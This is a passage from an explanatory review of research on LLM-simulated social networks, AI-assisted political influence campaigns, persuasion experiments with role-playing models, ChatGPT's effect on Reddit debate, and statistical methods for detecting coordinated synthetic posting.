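Suppose that in Marlow Bay, 80 per cent of encounters between members of the same party lead to a tie, among both real and simulated residents. For encounters between members of different parties, the figure is 30 per cent among real residents and 4 per cent among simulated ones. A reform raises the share of encounters that are between parties from 50 to 70 per cent. The share of ties that are between parties would then rise from 27 to 47 per cent among real residents, but only from 5 to 10 per cent in the simulation. A platform relying on the simulation might drop a reform that would have worked.

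Larooij and Törnberg found the same general patterns with a small Llama 3.2 model and DeepSeek-R1, but the personas could still be the common cause.

The results on attention are more reliable because they depend less on how partisans treat each other. The chronological feed cut the largest following from 203 accounts to 56. It also lowered the Gini coefficient for followers from 0.83 to 0.51, on a scale where 0 means everyone has the same number and a value close to 1 means one user has them all. These drops fit poorly with the argument that algorithms are not the main problem, since the original feed already promoted popular posts. Larooij and Törnberg describe their findings as a starting point and acknowledge that such simulations are hard to validate.

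### Networks checked against a survey

Researchers can test a simulated network against what real people report about their friends. In October 2026, Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues (2026) did this in *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure*, using 100 personas from an American survey. The respondents had reported, on a scale from 1 to 5, how many of their friends or family were Democrats and how many were Republicans. Five models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families chose friends for each persona from among the others.

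The researchers first checked whether the networks had a realistic structure, using five measures such as the average number of friends. Only 332 of 1,000 networks fell within the range of real ones on all five. None passed when the model chose from five candidates at a time, compared with 80 per cent when it chose from 50.

They then compared each persona's friends with what the respondent had reported. Both Llama models and the larger Qwen model gave people too many friends from their own party and too few from the other. For Llama-3.1-70B, some of these errors exceeded one point on the five-point scale. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B generally gave people too few Republican friends, even when the persona was a Republican. Yet 61 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's networks were structurally realistic, the largest share of any model.

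The mismatch reversed when the models considered one candidate at a time. For several models, the personas' friends then matched the survey better, but only 2 per cent of the networks had a realistic structure.

Two simulated networks could also have almost the same overall sorting by party but give the same persona different friends. Suppose one simulation gives Democratic landlord A two Republican friends and Democratic landlord B eight, while another gives A eight and B two. Both have ten such friendships in total, but they can't both be right about either landlord.

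The survey is an imperfect benchmark because it asked about friends or family, and people don't choose their relatives. The models chose freely from 100 strangers, so they might produce more political separation even if they reproduced people's preferences perfectly. This difference doesn't readily explain why two of the models gave Republicans too few Republican friends.

### Simulations as a first test

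A simulation with known faults may still help researchers choose which ideas to test on people. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, using 13,835 simulated users, all run on GPT-4o-mini. Each persona had a name, age, gender and education but no political party, which avoids the most obvious source of partisan exaggeration. At each of 20 steps, a user saw 40 real Twitter posts and could like, repost, comment or follow.

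The aim was to find ways of getting people to engage with reliable news:

| Change to the feed | Estimated share of actions involving news |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 7.6% |
| Four news posts added | 12.0% |
| Two news posts added under celebrities' names | 15.0% |
| Two news posts added near the top | 40.8% |

Li and colleagues compared the effect of adding news to a feed with the effect found in an earlier field experiment on people. To allow for different amounts of added news, they divided the increase in news's share of engagement by the increase in its share of the feed. Two extra posts in a feed of 40 raise news's share of the feed by about 5 percentage points, and its share of engagement rose by 6.5 points, so the ratio is roughly 1.3. The human experiment gave a similar ratio, although it measured how much news people watched, not what they liked or shared.

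This comparison doesn't cover the largest effect in the table, GPT-4o-mini's preference for the first few posts. People notice the top of a feed partly because they stop scrolling, but the model received all 40 posts in one prompt, so its preference could come from how it processes long prompts. The result is a good reason to test how the position of news posts affects people, and Li and colleagues say simulations should supplement human experiments, not replace them.

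Validating one effect also doesn't validate a whole simulation. Showing that simulated users respond realistically to extra news provides little evidence about whether they would follow a political opponent. To support Larooij and Törnberg's conclusions in the same way, researchers would need an experiment that changed real people's feeds and recorded whom they followed.

### Invented speakers on real platforms

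OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, documents two political influence campaigns that used ChatGPT. One, which originated in Iran, used seven invented journalists. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that nearly 100 articles appeared under the journalists' names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The campaign also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, but these attracted few likes, views or replies.

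The other campaign was Russian and operated in Latin America through a fake research organisation. Local employees, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, did much of the organisation's published research. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operatives mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. OpenAI found that false stories placed in established media reached more people than campaigns built on fake accounts. A few invented authors published by a respectable outlet may therefore matter more than a large number of fake accounts.

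OpenAI can observe only the use of its own models, and some of its evidence comes from reports in which the operatives claimed credit for events they hadn't caused. An earlier campaign described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) used invented personas of Americans and Chinese immigrants, and the company found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity.

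A *New York Times* investigation in September 2026 found automation on a larger scale. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary (2026), state-backed groups in China and Iran and two private Israeli firms had used AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to run thousands of fake accounts. One of the firms, IntelEye, used the Chinese model DeepSeek to run about 1,000 accounts before an Israeli election. The accounts posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

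IntelEye denied running influence campaigns and described the work as defensive research. One of its founders said the accounts' comments hadn't been very successful at increasing engagement. The case also shows that synthetic accounts don't all have to support one side, so a mixture of opinions doesn't prove that the speakers are independent.

### Whether the posts change minds

None of these figures for accounts or articles measures a change in opinion. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of influence campaigns, but considers their effect on public opinion an open question.

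Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether giving a language model a political identity makes its messages more persuasive (*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, 2025). In late 2023, they recruited 4,955 Americans, about half from each party. Participants outside the control group each read three messages, on vaccine mandates, whether American elections are rigged, and deporting immigrants.

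GPT-4 wrote some of the messages with no assigned identity, some as a partisan Democrat and some as a partisan Republican. Professional political consultants wrote the rest. All four kinds of writer argued both for and against each position, which made eight groups of readers plus the control group. GPT-4 was therefore always told which side to argue, and the experiment measured the effect of adding a party identity to that instruction.

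This table shows how much more or less GPT-4's messages persuaded readers when it wrote as a member of their own party, in points on a 100-point scale:

| Compared with | Arguing for a position | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with no identity | 1.2 more | 1.3 less |
| GPT-4 as a member of the other party | 1.7 more | 0.6 more |
| Human consultants | 4.2 more | 1.1 more |

Only the 4.2-point advantage was statistically significant. Matching the reader's party did help on particular claims. It outperformed writing as the other party by 4.3 points for messages arguing that elections are rigged and by 3.7 points for messages against vaccine mandates.

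Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have portrayed partisans in an off-putting or stereotypical way. But readers recognised the intended party only 46 per cent of the time, and a crude stereotype should have been easier to spot. The prompt also told GPT-4 to avoid obvious party cues, and the researchers acknowledge that a message that openly stated its author's party might have worked better.

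GPT-4 outperformed the consultants only on right-leaning messages. All the consultants were Democrats, so they may have been worse at arguing for positions they disagreed with.

A stance instruction seems to matter more for persuasion than a party identity. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), people who talked to a model instructed to argue for one side moved towards that side, but there was no significant effect when the model discussed the subject without such instructions. The evidence on party identity comes from a separate study with a different format, so the two cues were not compared directly.

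Newer models are persuasive in conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. In one part of the study, people either talked with a chatbot or watched a 30- to 60-second video. A social media post that someone scrolls past is more like the video.

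These experiments also leave out the main danger of a large synthetic public, which is that readers may take its size as evidence of what other people think. If n speakers have an average correlation of r between their opinions, they provide about as much information as this number of independent speakers:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Suppose 1,000 accounts oppose the Marlow Bay rent cap, with an average correlation of 0.1 between their opinions. Together they provide about as much information about local opinion as 10 independent residents. A reader who treats them as 1,000 separate people could badly misjudge what the town thinks, even if no single post is persuasive. To measure this effect, researchers would have to vary the number of similar posts people saw and then ask them how common they thought the opinion was.

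Some campaigns may aim to change what people talk about rather than what they believe, and a test of persuasion would measure the wrong outcome for them. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, present research from Clemson University that tracked invented Russian stories about Ukraine's president through social media and into Google searches.

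### Reddit after ChatGPT

Ordinary users can also make political debate more uniform by having a model help with their comments. The Reddit study by Wang and colleagues linked ChatGPT's release to stronger ideological positions but less hostility. The shift towards stronger positions was concentrated among people who commented less often, whose comments also showed the strongest signs of model use. More active users became more civil but showed little similar change in ideology.

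The fall in hostility doesn't mean that comments became less emotional. The researchers found no notable relationship between language-model use and emotional content.

Researchers had to infer model use from signs such as a comment's length and its passive verbs, but people who write long, careful comments can show the same signs. Suppose a model helped with 10 per cent of comments, and a test flags 70 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. Of every 1,000 comments, it would flag 70 that involved a model and 90 that didn't, so most of the flagged comments would be entirely human.

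Wang and colleagues argue that individual mistakes are unlikely to create a pattern across millions of comments. That is reasonable if the mistakes are random, but if careful writers also tend to have stronger political views, the flagged comments will look more ideological even if ChatGPT changed nothing. The evidence from less active users is more convincing because their writing changed after ChatGPT's release.

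The measure of ideology could cause a similar problem. It compares words and phrases in the comments with those used by each party in Congress. A model that turns slang into formal political language might therefore raise a comment's ideological score without changing the opinion it expresses. Human readers could check this by rating the positions in a sample of comments from before and after ChatGPT's release.

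### Finding campaigns through repetition

A single short post contains little evidence of whether AI wrote it, so some researchers look for patterns across many posts. Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, scored each message for signs of AI generation and then combined the scores by user, topic and period. The method recovered clear patterns in tests that mixed GPT-generated campaigns into real messages. In data from the 2024 American presidential election, it detected increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity.

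Combining messages helps detection. Suppose a detector gives human messages an average score of 0.3 and generated ones 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.25 for both. A single message that scores 0.5 could easily have been written by a person. But the average of 50 independent scores has a standard error of 0.25/√50, or about 0.035, so an average of 0.5 would be very surprising if people had written the messages.

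More messages don't help if the detector makes the same mistake every time. For example, a council official who always writes in formal, predictable sentences would keep getting high scores. The election data has no complete record of which messages a model wrote, so the estimated increase is less certain than the results of the controlled test.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*, looked for coordination without trying to identify AI-generated text. They collected 353,223 records from six Telegram channels and nine Reddit communities and combined four signals: low lexical diversity, bursts of posting, repeated rhetoric and posts with similar meanings. They measured lexical diversity within a moving window of fixed length to remove the effect of text size.

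A common measure of bursts is

burstiness = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

where μ is the average time between posts and σ is the standard deviation. Perfectly regular posting gives −1, and posting at random moments gives about 0. The pro-Russian channel IntelSlava scored between 0.48 and 0.73. It also had the least varied vocabulary and shared the most rhetoric with other channels, and it had the highest combined score in four of the six periods studied.

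Posts from Rybar, another pro-Russian channel, were the most uniform in meaning, but the channel had the lowest combined score in every period. Its posts were in Russian, so they shared almost no wording with English-language channels and their vocabulary looked more varied. Antonakaki and Ioannidis conclude that no single signal is enough. But even with their combined score, a channel could repeat a foreign campaign's message in translation and still appear independent.

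A high score can also occur without a hidden campaign. IntelSlava collects material from other sources, so some repetition is normal, and news events produce bursts of posting by real people. If the Marlow Bay tenants' union emailed its members a sample post on the night of the vote, hundreds of them might publish nearly the same words within an hour. Those posts would be highly coordinated, but they would all come from real people.
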